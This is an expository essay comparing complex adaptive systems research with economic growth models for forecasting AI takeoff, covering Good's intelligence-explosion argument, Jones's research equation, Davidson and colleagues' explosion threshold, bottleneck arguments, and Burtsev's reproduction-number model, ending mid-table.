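# Complex adaptive systems research and the forecasting of AI takeoff

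## What takeoff is and what complexity research studies

AI takeoff is a possible period in which AI capabilities, or their effects on the economy, grow much faster than before. People usually expect one because AI helps to build better AI. Most quantitative forecasts of takeoff come from economic growth models, which describe output and technology with a few aggregate equations. Complex adaptive systems research is a different tradition that grew out of physics, biology, computer science and economics. It studies systems of many interacting parts, such as markets, cities and insect colonies, whose behaviour cannot be predicted from one typical part. Its researchers have recently begun to study AI, and it is an open question how much their tools add to what the growth models predict.

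### Three things that could take off

People who argue about takeoff often have different quantities in mind. One is capability, or what AI systems can do. A common measure is the length of the tasks a model can reliably finish on its own, based on the time a skilled human would need. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length had been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

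The pace of AI research is distinct from the capability of AI models. Anthropic noted that benchmarks reveal a lot about what a model can do but cannot show how much it speeds up the development of the next one. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies. Models could become far better at programming while research hardly sped up, if a shortage of computing power limited researchers' experiments.

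Takeoff could also show up in economic output. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus concluded that the world was not near an "economic singularity", a boundary past which advances in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now follows twelve indicators of such a change in *Tracking the economic singularity*. In June 2026 it found no decisive evidence of takeoff. Seven indicators were neutral, including growth in output and in productivity, while three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both shares have been climbing for a long time and the lab compares each indicator with a trend that it holds flat after 2010. A share that kept rising as before can therefore score as strong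 evidence.

So capability was doubling every few months while output growth stayed near its historical average. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff". Its main measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. This concerns only capability, since it is defined by what AI could do. Impact depends much more on deployment decisions and bottlenecks. Other writers define takeoff by output alone. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compares several definitions, including that of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who calls takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve faster growth than the world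 economy has ever sustained.

### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The idea that AI could drive its own improvement is usually credited to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

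Good's premises imply that each machine could build a better one, but not how much better, so they don't establish that an intelligence explosion would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much each round of improvement would yield if an AI put its gains in thinking power back into improving itself. Suppose that w units of mental work produce an improvement of log(w). With w at 1,000, the first round yields an improvement of 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the improvement to 6.915 in the second round, and the third round adds less than 0.00001. Each machine in this series designs a better successor, but the improvement levels off at about 6.915 instead of growing explosively.

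The argument for poor returns is that search problems tend to be exponentially large and that the easy discoveries are made first. Yudkowsky was inclined to expect better returns. He argued that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and that humans have never been able to use the results of science to make their own brains larger or faster, as an AI could. He called his evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also distinguished Good's thesis from a general economic speed-up. In one model by the economist Robin Hanson, for example, software copies of human brains make the economy double within months, although none of the minds in the model is smarter than a human.

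Recursive self-improvement, as Ord (2026) uses the term in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, whether or not humans still take part. It includes cases where people do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". A headline that recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore be true in Ord's sense but false in Anthropic's. Neither sense implies self-sustaining acceleration, which is growth that keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as researchers and computing power stay fixed. Similarly, the survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that an experiment in which a system gets better at improving itself over a few generations does not show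 that the gains compound.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let A be some measure of AI capability and dA/dt the speed at which it rises. Many models of recursive self-improvement come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k sets the overall pace, and r sets how much capability speeds up further progress. If r is 0, capability has no effect on the pace and A grows linearly. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so A grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the one before and growth is hyperbolic.

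A case with numbers shows how different these are. Start at A = 1 and set k = 0.5.

| Time | Linear (r = 0) | Exponential (r = 1) | Hyperbolic (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 3.9 | 2.95 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 3 | 7.4 | infinite |

The last entry is a sum of waiting times. Each small gain dA takes a time of dA divided by 0.5A^1.5, and these times add up to exactly 4 as A goes from 1 to infinity. (The full solution is A = 16/(4 − t)^2.) Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. The date depends heavily on r. Lowering r from 1.5 to 1.1 moves it to 20, and at r = 1 there is no such date.

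Growth will not actually become infinite at t = 4, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes it will. Real growth runs into limits, which can be invisible early on. Exponential growth with a small damping term, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, looks purely exponential while A is far below K, then levels off at K. Hyperbolic growth should meet a similar limit, whether in chips, algorithms or training data. Physicists treat an infinity in a model as a sign that the model must break down there, and Ord suggests reading this one the same way. On that reading, some effect that the equation leaves out has to take over before t = 4, though the equation could still be a good guide through many doublings before then.

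Ord gives two warnings about looking for takeoff in data. First, the shape of a curve depends on the scale. Progress in computer chess looks roughly linear in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, and the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially over the same years. Some measures can even reach infinity without any dramatic change in the system. If a system stops making mistakes, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate only rises to 100%. Second, rising growth rates do not prove hyperbolic growth. A measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would eventually exceed any exponential but still be finite on every date.

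### Complex adaptive systems and the Santa Fe programme

The single A in the equation above stands in for companies, researchers, chip factories, models, customers and regulators, all reacting to one another. In Herbert Simon's classic description, a system is complex if many parts "interact in a non-simple way", so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer the whole. The system is adaptive if the parts also change their behaviour in response to each other. Unlike gas molecules, drivers are adaptive because they switch routes when they hear of a traffic jam. New America's *Complexity and Global AI Governance* adds a trait that matters for takeoff: such systems tend to settle into a steady state or a repeating cycle, and can then shift abruptly to another. A threshold is the point at which a small extra push causes such a shift.

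Much of the field's work on economies goes back to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. According to *Complexity Economics*, by Arthur, Beinhocker and Stanger, the physicists Philip Anderson and David Pines and the economist Kenneth Arrow organised a conference there in September 1987 on the economy as an evolving complex system. Ten economists and ten natural scientists talked for ten days. A year later the institute started its first research programme, with money from Citibank and led by the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *Some Background to Complexity Economics*, a 2023 talk, Arthur recalled weeks of debate over what to do, until the bank's chairman sent word that any work would be fine if it concerned the foundations of economics and was not conventional.

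The group stopped assuming equilibrium, the state in which everyone's behaviour fits the outcome it produces, so that nobody has a reason to change. An equilibrium could still emerge in their models, but it was not built in. They also let the actors differ. Actors who differ cannot know how the others think, so each faces an ill-defined problem with no optimal solution to calculate. John Holland, a computer scientist who had spent decades on programs that learn in poorly understood situations, proposed giving each simulated actor a set of rules of thumb and letting it drop those that work badly and try new ones.

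Arthur (2021), in *Foundations of Complexity Economics*, compares the resulting habits with those of standard economics. Standard models usually have representative actors who optimise, interact uniformly and already behave in ways consistent with the outcome. Complexity models have diverse actors who explore, interact through networks and keep reacting to what they have jointly brought about. In these models, early accidents can decide which of several outcomes the system ends up in. Networks have also proved useful in practice for mapping how financial distress spreads and where supply chains are vulnerable, as Mealy, Bednar and colleagues note in the *Introduction* to the institute's fourth volume on the economy.

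Arthur warns that his contrasts are general and allow exceptions, and increasing returns are an important one here. He lists increasing returns, where success breeds more success, as a mark of the complexity approach, but economists' growth models of takeoff already include them in the form of an r above 1. Anything complexity research adds beyond this feedback would have to come from the variety of actors, the networks, the thresholds and the behaviour out of equilibrium.

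### Lessons for AI, and the dispute over the field's worth

The Santa Fe Institute's *Measuring AI in the world* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind approached the institute in 2024 about how to evaluate models that act in the world, and that most of the leading AI companies sent people to a three-day meeting in March 2025. The fullest statement of what complexity research can teach about AI comes from outside the institute, in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025), which argues that AI systems and their surroundings share the hallmarks of complex systems. Inputs grow exponentially, with the computing power used in training rising four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. A model's average prediction error falls smoothly as the inputs grow, yet particular abilities can appear suddenly. Outputs feed back into inputs, as when models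 train on text that earlier models wrote. Because many products rest on a few underlying models, one defect can show up in all of them at once.

Kolt and colleagues draw three lessons for regulators: act early and at scale, build institutions that adjust as information comes in, and set risk thresholds without waiting for complete evidence. The argument for acting early comes from epidemics. When harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies the damage, while the burdens of early precautions often only add up. This argument is sound if the harm spreads this way, which Kolt and colleagues say regulators must judge case by case.

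The lessons offer little help with forecasting takeoff. They contain no growth rate or threshold value, and the paper says that forecasting the precise contours of AI's newer feedback loops is probably impossible. Its comparison of new abilities to phase transitions, such as water freezing, is an analogy. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, in late 2024, when earlier models had managed 2%. That jump could be a phase transition, but it could equally be a steep but steady trend that people happened to measure twice.

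A general difficulty with the field is that, by New America's account, most biological, technological and human systems are complex adaptive systems. The label fits nearly everything, so the label alone can't be used to forecast anything. Some researchers still make large claims for the field. In *Complexity and Paradigm Change in Economics*, Beinhocker and Bednar argue that complexity economics could help build a new paradigm to replace the dominant ones of the twentieth century. Arthur is more modest and, according to the Santa Fe Institute, has conceded that complexity does not fix every limitation of standard theory.

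In 1978 the economist Robert Lucas published a model of how share prices follow company earnings, in which all investors are identical. In 1988 Arthur and Holland assembled a team to rebuild it on a computer with investors who differed from one another and learned. Thomas Sargent, a leading theorist, bet that the prices would settle on Lucas's solution. At first he seemed to have won, since the two price series looked very similar. Then the team plotted them against each other and found bubbles, crashes and alternating spells of calm and turbulence in their own version. Their version also had plenty of trading, whereas nobody trades in Lucas's model because identical investors all want to buy or all want to sell.

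Sargent was nearly right about the price level, and Arthur, who tells the story, was right that the differences matter. The result shows that varied, learning investors are enough to produce crashes, but it does not predict when one will come. Investors will trade in any model where they disagree, so the trading volume is evidence against identical investors but does not support Santa Fe's particular rules. After the talk, a law professor asked Arthur how to keep such simulations from giving absurd results. Arthur suggested rerunning a fairly simple model under slightly different assumptions until one has a good intuition for it, and then looking at reality. That is reasonable advice for a researcher, but it gives an outsider little to check.

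Arthur asks whether a new method can solve problems that the old one cannot, or at least explain them better. Forecasting needs a stricter test, which is whether the tool yields a checkable prediction that differs from a growth model's. Redescribing hyperbolic growth in the language of tipping points would fail this test. A tool would pass if it specified a measurable quantity, in an AI company or in the wider economy, and the value at which growth should depart from the path the aggregate equation predicts.

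## The economic growth models of takeoff

The equation dA/dt = kA^r does not specify what determines r. Growth economists derive r from assumptions about how much more a larger research force discovers and how quickly discoveries become harder to make. Their models yield thresholds and sometimes dates, so any tool from complexity research has to improve on them.

### Jones's research equation

In *Growth and Ideas*, the economist Charles Jones treats knowledge as one more good that people produce. In the notation that recent work on AI uses, his equation is:

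dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, or the level of technology. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas. Jones suspects that λ is lower, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's discoveries. At λ = 0.5, doubling the flow takes four times as many researchers.

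The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. Existing ideas can make researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders, but they can also leave fewer easy ideas to find. The term A^(1−β) combines the two effects (Jones writes φ for 1−β). At β = 0, research output rises in proportion to existing knowledge, so a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth. Between 0 and 1, knowledge still helps, but less than proportionally. Above 1, each discovery slows the next one.

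Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ/A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, the denominator keeps rising, so growth slows. Growth stays steady only if L^λ and A^β rise at the same rate, which makes the long-run growth rate λn/β, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ = 1, β = 3 and the number of researchers growing 3% a year, technology grows 1% a year. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research within the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

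Now suppose that AI does all the research. The research force is then the amount of compute, C, times the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research each unit of compute performs. If A is that efficiency, CA takes the place of L:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

The exponent r from the earlier equation is therefore 1+λ−β. If λ is greater than β, software efficiency grows hyperbolically even on a fixed stock of chips. An automated research force, unlike a human one, grows immediately when its discoveries make software more efficient. If AI performs only a share f of the research tasks, the exponent in the simplest version of the model becomes 1+λf−β, and growth is hyperbolic if λf exceeds β.

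### From one equation to models of compute

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process more than two centuries old. It starts from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which machines take over production one task at a time. In Zeira's model, more automation means faster growth and a larger share of income for the owners of capital. But for most of the twentieth century, US growth and capital's share stayed roughly constant while automation continued.

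Aghion and his co-authors resolved the conflict with an idea from William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that fast-improving sectors tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became far more productive and now accounts for a small part of output, while services that are hard to speed up account for more. If every task is essential, growth depends on the tasks that improve slowest. Growth can therefore stay steady even as machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year and the economy approaches complete automation. The same logic can prevent an explosion when AI automates research. But completely automating research removes the human bottleneck. The exponent on A then becomes the one derived above with λ set to 1, which allows a finite-time singularity.

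The 2017 paper has one kind of research, no measure of compute, and a pace of automation that the modeller chooses. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model addresses all three limitations. In it, better chips, better software and more spending on chips all increase the effective compute available for training. Effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can perform, and automating those tasks speeds up research on chips and software. Davidson's median estimate for the time from 20% to 100% automation was about three years. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI built a similar chain into GATE, a model of the full economy in which a forward-looking planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research.

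Both models work by simulation. They have so many parameters that a user can't easily tell which assumption produces a result. Newer work has therefore replaced them as the standard of comparison.

### Three research sectors and a loop through the economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reduce the question to a condition that a reader can check by hand. Their model has three research sectors. Software research improves algorithms, hardware research improves chips, and general research improves technology in the rest of the economy. A further sector produces goods and services. AI can take over some of the human tasks in each one, and growth becomes explosive, meaning hyperbolic, if:

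f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of a sector's human tasks that AI has taken over. The sectors are the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A). Each β measures a sector's diminishing returns, with λ taken as 1, and α is the share of income that goes to capital.

The condition follows from tracing the effects of a 1% increase in AI labour through the economy. The increase raises total effort in software research by f_S percent, which, after diminishing returns, improves software by f_S/β_S percent in the long run. By the same reasoning, hardware improves by f_H/β_H percent. Better software gets more work out of each chip, and better hardware provides more computing power per dollar, so both improvements increase AI labour again, forming the technological feedback loop.

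The other loop runs through income. More AI labour raises output directly, which gives the term f_Y, and indirectly, by improving general technology. The extra output also pays for more ordinary capital, which raises output again, and the factor 1/(1−α) accounts for this. An economy with higher output can buy more chips. If the four terms add up to more than 1, a 1% increase in AI labour eventually produces a further increase of more than 1%.

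A sector's β comes from dividing the growth rate of its research effort by the growth rate of its technology. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues took these estimates from earlier studies of research productivity and algorithmic progress, as they explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same work. The values differ widely. Chip technology has grown about five times as fast as chip research effort, while in the general economy research effort has grown about three times as fast as technology.

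| Sector | β | Weight of each automated task |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | none | 1 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| General research | 3.1 | about 0.5 |

The thresholds in the paper follow from these weights. If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, the weights add up to about 7.5, and growth becomes explosive once that share passes 1/7.5, or 13%. With automation only in software and hardware research, the weights add up to 6 and the threshold is 17%. Hardware research alone has a threshold of 20%. (The column gives hardware ten times the weight of final production, but the β values give five.)

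On these numbers, software research alone cannot pass the threshold. Even complete automation brings the sum only to 1, where software improves exponentially as long as the stock of chips stays fixed. A β_S of 0.8 would raise the sum to 1.25 and make growth explosive, while a β_S of 1.2 would lower it to 0.83 and make progress fade. The research organisation Forethought had reached a similar view by judgement in *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, a forerunner of the paper. It put the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, compared with 65% for a loop through chip technology and 80% for one through chip production.

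Automating production alone also brings the sum to 1. This is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's finding, from a review of earlier models, that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

Growth does not rise in proportion to automation. If the sum is s, each round of feedback is s times as large as the one before, and the rounds add up to 1/(1−s) times the initial gain. This multiplier is 2.5 at s = 0.6 and 10 at s = 0.9. By the column's calculation, automating 8% of tasks everywhere is enough to double long-run growth, and the threshold for explosive growth is 13%. An error of a few percentage points in measuring automation can therefore change the forecast from doubled growth to explosive growth.

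The hardware weight deserves the most scrutiny because it makes up most of the total and is based on the history of chip-making. If future diminishing returns in hardware were twice as strong (β_H = 0.4), the weight would halve. The threshold for hardware research alone would rise from 20% to 40%, and the threshold for equal automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 20%.

Davidson and his co-authors point out that output might take many decades to diverge after an economy narrowly passes the threshold. To estimate the timing, they ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI performs all of software research and 5% of tasks in every other sector. This brings the sum to about 1.3, and the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Most of the 1.3 comes from assuming that AI does all software research. The six years start when AI reaches this level of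 automation, not today, and the simulation leaves out bottlenecks.

### Bottlenecks and the speed of automation

The 13% figure depends on Zeira's assumption that tasks combine in what is known as the Cobb-Douglas form. Under this form, a large enough supply of one task can make up for a shortage of any other, and each task keeps the same share of total spending however cheap it becomes. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between tasks when relative prices change, is exactly 1. Aghion and his co-authors had dropped this assumption in 2017 because it did not fit a century of automation with steady growth. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge the weakness and call their result a statement about possibility.

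With an elasticity below 1, the economy has bottlenecks, which Jones calls weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the comparison as an informal hindcast, arguing that few people who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted growth of only 2% a year.

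Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the idea. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, while nothing else changes. With an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. At σ = 0.5, infinite productivity in everything software now does would raise output by about 2%. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be under 1%. Infinite productivity in cognitive tasks worth a third of the economy would raise output by 18%, because the other two-thirds would still take as much labour and capital as before. These figures hold the rest of technology fixed, so they exclude any research that the infinitely productive tasks might speed up.

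Jones and Tonetti's full model includes research. Better technology makes machines cheaper than people at more tasks, and this automation speeds up production and the discovery of further ideas. If machines improve as fast as they have in US private business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with no acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% in 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The computer-industry case starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it is better read as an extreme than as a forecast.

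Even in the slow case, long-run growth is 19% a year, although the economy takes more than a century to approach that rate. The model's own measure of feedback strength is 0.95 for private business, and growth becomes explosive above 1. At 0.9, the long-run rate would be 9% a year. Early growth data also can't show which path the economy is following. Jones and Tonetti simulated versions in which all tasks are eventually automated and versions in which 3% never are, and the paths were indistinguishable for 75 years.

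The historical inputs are also shaky. To estimate past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each sector and judge when each became automated. From the answers, they estimate that machines performed 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation actually happened at half that pace, the estimate of how much faster mach

productivity grew than human productivity in private business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

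Davidson and his co-authors respond to the bottleneck argument by accepting that, when some tasks need people, each AI worker matters less as the supply of AI workers grows. In their condition, the weight of the automated tasks then falls, and growth slows. They show that AI can offset this by taking over new tasks fast enough. The 2017 model already contained a version of the point, since automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year was enough to keep growth steady. Both sides accept this mechanism but disagree about its speed, which depends on how quickly AI learns the tasks people still do and how quickly firms hand them over.

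The two papers also describe different kinds of takeoff. Jones and Tonetti model research as something the economy buys with ordinary output, so automating production automates research to the same degree. Their model cannot represent an AI company that has automated nearly all of its own research while nurses and electricians work much as before. Davidson and his co-authors can represent that company, but their six-year simulation has no bottlenecks. Weak links in the wider economy are a strong reason to expect output to rise slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI capability, which depends on the weak links within AI research.

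*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that research also needs chips to test ideas and data for training, so a shortage of either could slow software progress however many automated researchers there are. Ability could also be a limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, which cannot make up for a skill that none of them has, so acceleration depends partly on AI continuing to become capable of new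 tasks.

### A rival explanation of steady growth

All of these forecasts assume some version of Jones's view that ideas are getting harder to find, which is his explanation for why growth has stayed steady while the number of researchers rose. The economist Philip Trammell worries in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that people who forecast the effects of AI have relied too heavily on this explanation. He attributes this partly to accidents, such as Jones's long-standing interest in AI.

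In the rival "second-wave" models, a constant research force can improve each product exponentially. A larger population invents more products and spreads its researchers across them, so the effort per product, and with it the growth rate, stays about the same. The two explanations fit the same history but have different implications for automation. If research on each product runs into severe limits, such that no team, however large, can double a factory's efficiency in five minutes, full automation raises growth without bound but never produces a finite-time singularity. Alternatively, the economy may have wasted its researchers on trivially different products. Automated researchers could then produce very fast growth by coordinating better, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than past generations of human researchers.

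Trammell finds the second possibility much less plausible. He also found that nearly all second-wave models wrongly imply that an economy could produce unlimited output almost immediately by rapidly cutting its range of products. His best guess is still that most of the slowdown in progress per researcher comes from ideas getting harder to find.

The objection matters most for the β values. A study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, one of the sources for the calibration above, showed that even individual products have needed growing research effort to keep improving at the same pace. But Trammell points out that inventors may replace a product once it becomes hard to improve. The measured β would then describe products that people were about to abandon and would be a poor guide to the economy as a whole. This casts more doubt on the forecasts for the whole economy than on those for a single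 line of research such as AI software.

### What the equations leave out

The models have very few actors. Jones and Tonetti use one representative firm in a competitive market, and Davidson and his co-authors use one stock of technology per sector. In reality, AI companies keep many discoveries secret and repeat one another's work. The exponent λ captures the average effect of this duplication, but it is a constant, so it cannot change when companies merge or stop publishing. Aghion and his co-authors, a partial exception, considered competition between firms and found that AI could even slow growth if it helps rivals take over an inventor's market and so discourages investment in research.

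Jones's equation also leaves out delays. In the equation, a new idea raises research productivity the moment someone has it. In practice, a new training method helps only after the next model has been trained, and a better chip helps only after a factory has made it. The sum in the explosion condition would be the same whether one cycle of the loop took a month or five years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the length of the cycle and several research organisations to a related model. Better measurement of the loop will not fill the gap by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates the loop's strength but leaves multiple research sectors and the economic loop to future work.

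The economic loop continues only if someone keeps buying chips. Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that the economy invests 20% of its output in capital every year, while GATE has a planner who looks ahead to decide how much to invest. Neither model includes investors who copy one another, borrow too much or lose confidence, so in both models a boom in data centres cannot end in a crash that stalls the loop for several years.

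People also change their behaviour in response to what AI does. A serious accident might lead a government to restrict large training runs, which would reduce C. A rival's breakthrough might lead a company to shorten its safety tests, which would speed up the next cycle of the loop. In these models, neither response can happen unless the modeller writes it in beforehand.

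## Feedback thresholds, delays and networks

In September 2026, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences published *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which models AI research with feedback delays and separate companies. Its central quantity is adapted from epidemiology's reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. A disease spreads if that number is above one. Burtsev's version divides the strength of the feedback loop in AI research by the damping against it. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the result is above one and fades if it is below one.

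### Burtsev's model term by term

Burtsev measures research capability, x, by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so every halving of the cost adds the same amount to x. Capability then grows according to:

dx/dt = b × f(x) × e^Φ

Here b sets the baseline pace of research, without feedback from AI (Burtsev writes r). The function f(x) describes how productive research is at capability x, and it falls as the easy improvements run out. The last factor is the boost from AI, which depends on how capable AI was a time τ ago, because an improvement has to pass through testing and training before it can speed up research.

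The recursive gain, a, measures how much a rise in capability would boost research if researchers could use everything the AI produced. At a = 3, raising x by 0.1 would then make research about 35% more productive. χ is the share of this gain that remains after some of the AI's ideas fail in testing or never make it into the next model. It can be high at a company whose staff quickly check AI-written experiments and low for a fully autonomous system whose output keeps failing tests, so it doesn't measure autonomy. The hardening rate, σ, measures how fast research becomes less productive as x rises. At σ = 2, raising x by 0.1 makes research about 18% less productive.

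The reproduction number is:

R = χa/σ

Suppose a lucky discovery puts x slightly above its expected path. Feedback speeds up further progress in proportion to χa, and hardening slows it in proportion to σ, so the lead grows if χa is larger than σ. The baseline pace b does not appear in R because it scales both effects equally, so a company that doubles its research staff makes faster progress but is no closer to the threshold. Burtsev adds that extra compute can raise R indirectly, for example by letting researchers test more of the AI's ideas.

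R changes as capability rises. Burtsev rescales x in his scenarios so that 0 is today's capability and 1 is the limit of the current research approach. He assumes that χ starts at 0.5 and climbs towards 1 along an S-curve, χ = 1/(1+e^(−kx)), with steepness k = 10. He also assumes that research productivity falls in proportion to (1−x)^β, with β = 2 (a different β from the one in Jones's equation). The hardening rate is then 2/(1−x), which rises without bound as x approaches 1.

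With a = 3, which Burtsev calls the weak supercritical case, R starts at 3 × 0.5/2 = 0.75. At first χ rises faster than hardening, so R passes 1 at about x = 0.11, peaks near 1.06 at about x = 0.2, and drops below 1 again at about x = 0.3. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI, broad competence across economically or scientifically relevant tasks) at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8, so the loop stops amplifying gains well before AGI.

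| Scenario | a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These results are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the values of a, k and β to produce different kinds of behaviour and says that no direct estimates constrain them. He set the delay at half a year, which he considered plausible, and chose b so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, close to the median answers in two expert surveys. The experts presumably expected AI to give some help with research, so a true no-feedback baseline should reach AGI later than 2050. The 72-year gap also depends on where superintelligence is placed on the scale, and shrinks to 32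 years if it is moved from 0.8 to 0.7.

Crossing the threshold matters little in the weak case. Feedback and hardening nearly cancel as x goes from 0 to 0.5, so x keeps rising at close to its starting speed of 1/24 a year, and AGI takes a little over 12 years instead of 24. R is above 1 for about five of those years, but the lead from a lucky discovery grows by at most about 0.5% a year. The time saved comes from feedback offsetting hardening, which also happens when R is below 1. In the smooth-scaling case, R never exceeds 0.18, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

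The limit at x = 1 ends amplification in all of these scenarios. Burtsev regards this limit as specific to one research approach, so a new architecture or training method could move it. If a discovery in the weak case moved the limit from 1 to 1.5 just as AI reached x = 0.5, R would jump from 0.74 to 1.49. Takeoff could therefore come in separate bursts, each ending as researchers use up the ideas that a discovery opened up.

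### The same threshold in different notation

Much of this is growth economics in other symbols. Write g for χa, hold g and σ constant, and remove the delay. Research productivity then falls as e^(−σx) and feedback raises it as e^(gx), so dx/dt = be^((g−σ)x). Because x is a logarithm, it can be written as ln A, where A is the efficiency of AI research. Then dA/dt is A times dx/dt, which gives:

dA/dt = bA^(1+g−σ)

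The growth economists' exponent for fully automated research was 1+λ−β, where λ is the returns to extra research effort and β, from Jones, is the diminishing returns. Burtsev uses g in place of λ and σ in place of β. In the economists' notation, R is therefore λ/β, and R above 1 is the familiar condition that λ exceeds β. Burtsev acknowledges that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* independently derived a closely related threshold.

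This also clarifies Burtsev's claim that an AI research system can cross the threshold before anyone sees it accelerate. In the equation for dx/dt, with outside inputs fixed, progress starts to accelerate as soon as g exceeds σ, which is also when R crosses 1. People could still miss the acceleration because it is tiny at first, or because b is also changing as companies hire researchers and buy chips. Burtsev is right that fast progress alone proves nothing about R, but the same problem arises with the growth equation, where a larger research budget raises the growth rate without changing the exponent.

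The equivalence extends to several kinds of research. Suppose that a 1% improvement in hardware raises the output of software research by φ_S percent, and a 1% improvement in software raises the output of hardware research by φ_H percent. After diminishing returns, software eventually improves by φ_S/β_S percent and hardware by φ_H/β_H percent. A gain that passes from software to hardware and back is multiplied by both fractions, so it grows if β_S β_H < φ_S φ_H.

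Burtsev's method for several actors is to put such fractions in a matrix, with a row for each receiver and a column for each source:

| | From software | From hardware |
|---|---|---|
| To software | 0 | φ_S/β_S |
| To hardware | φ_H/β_H | 0 |

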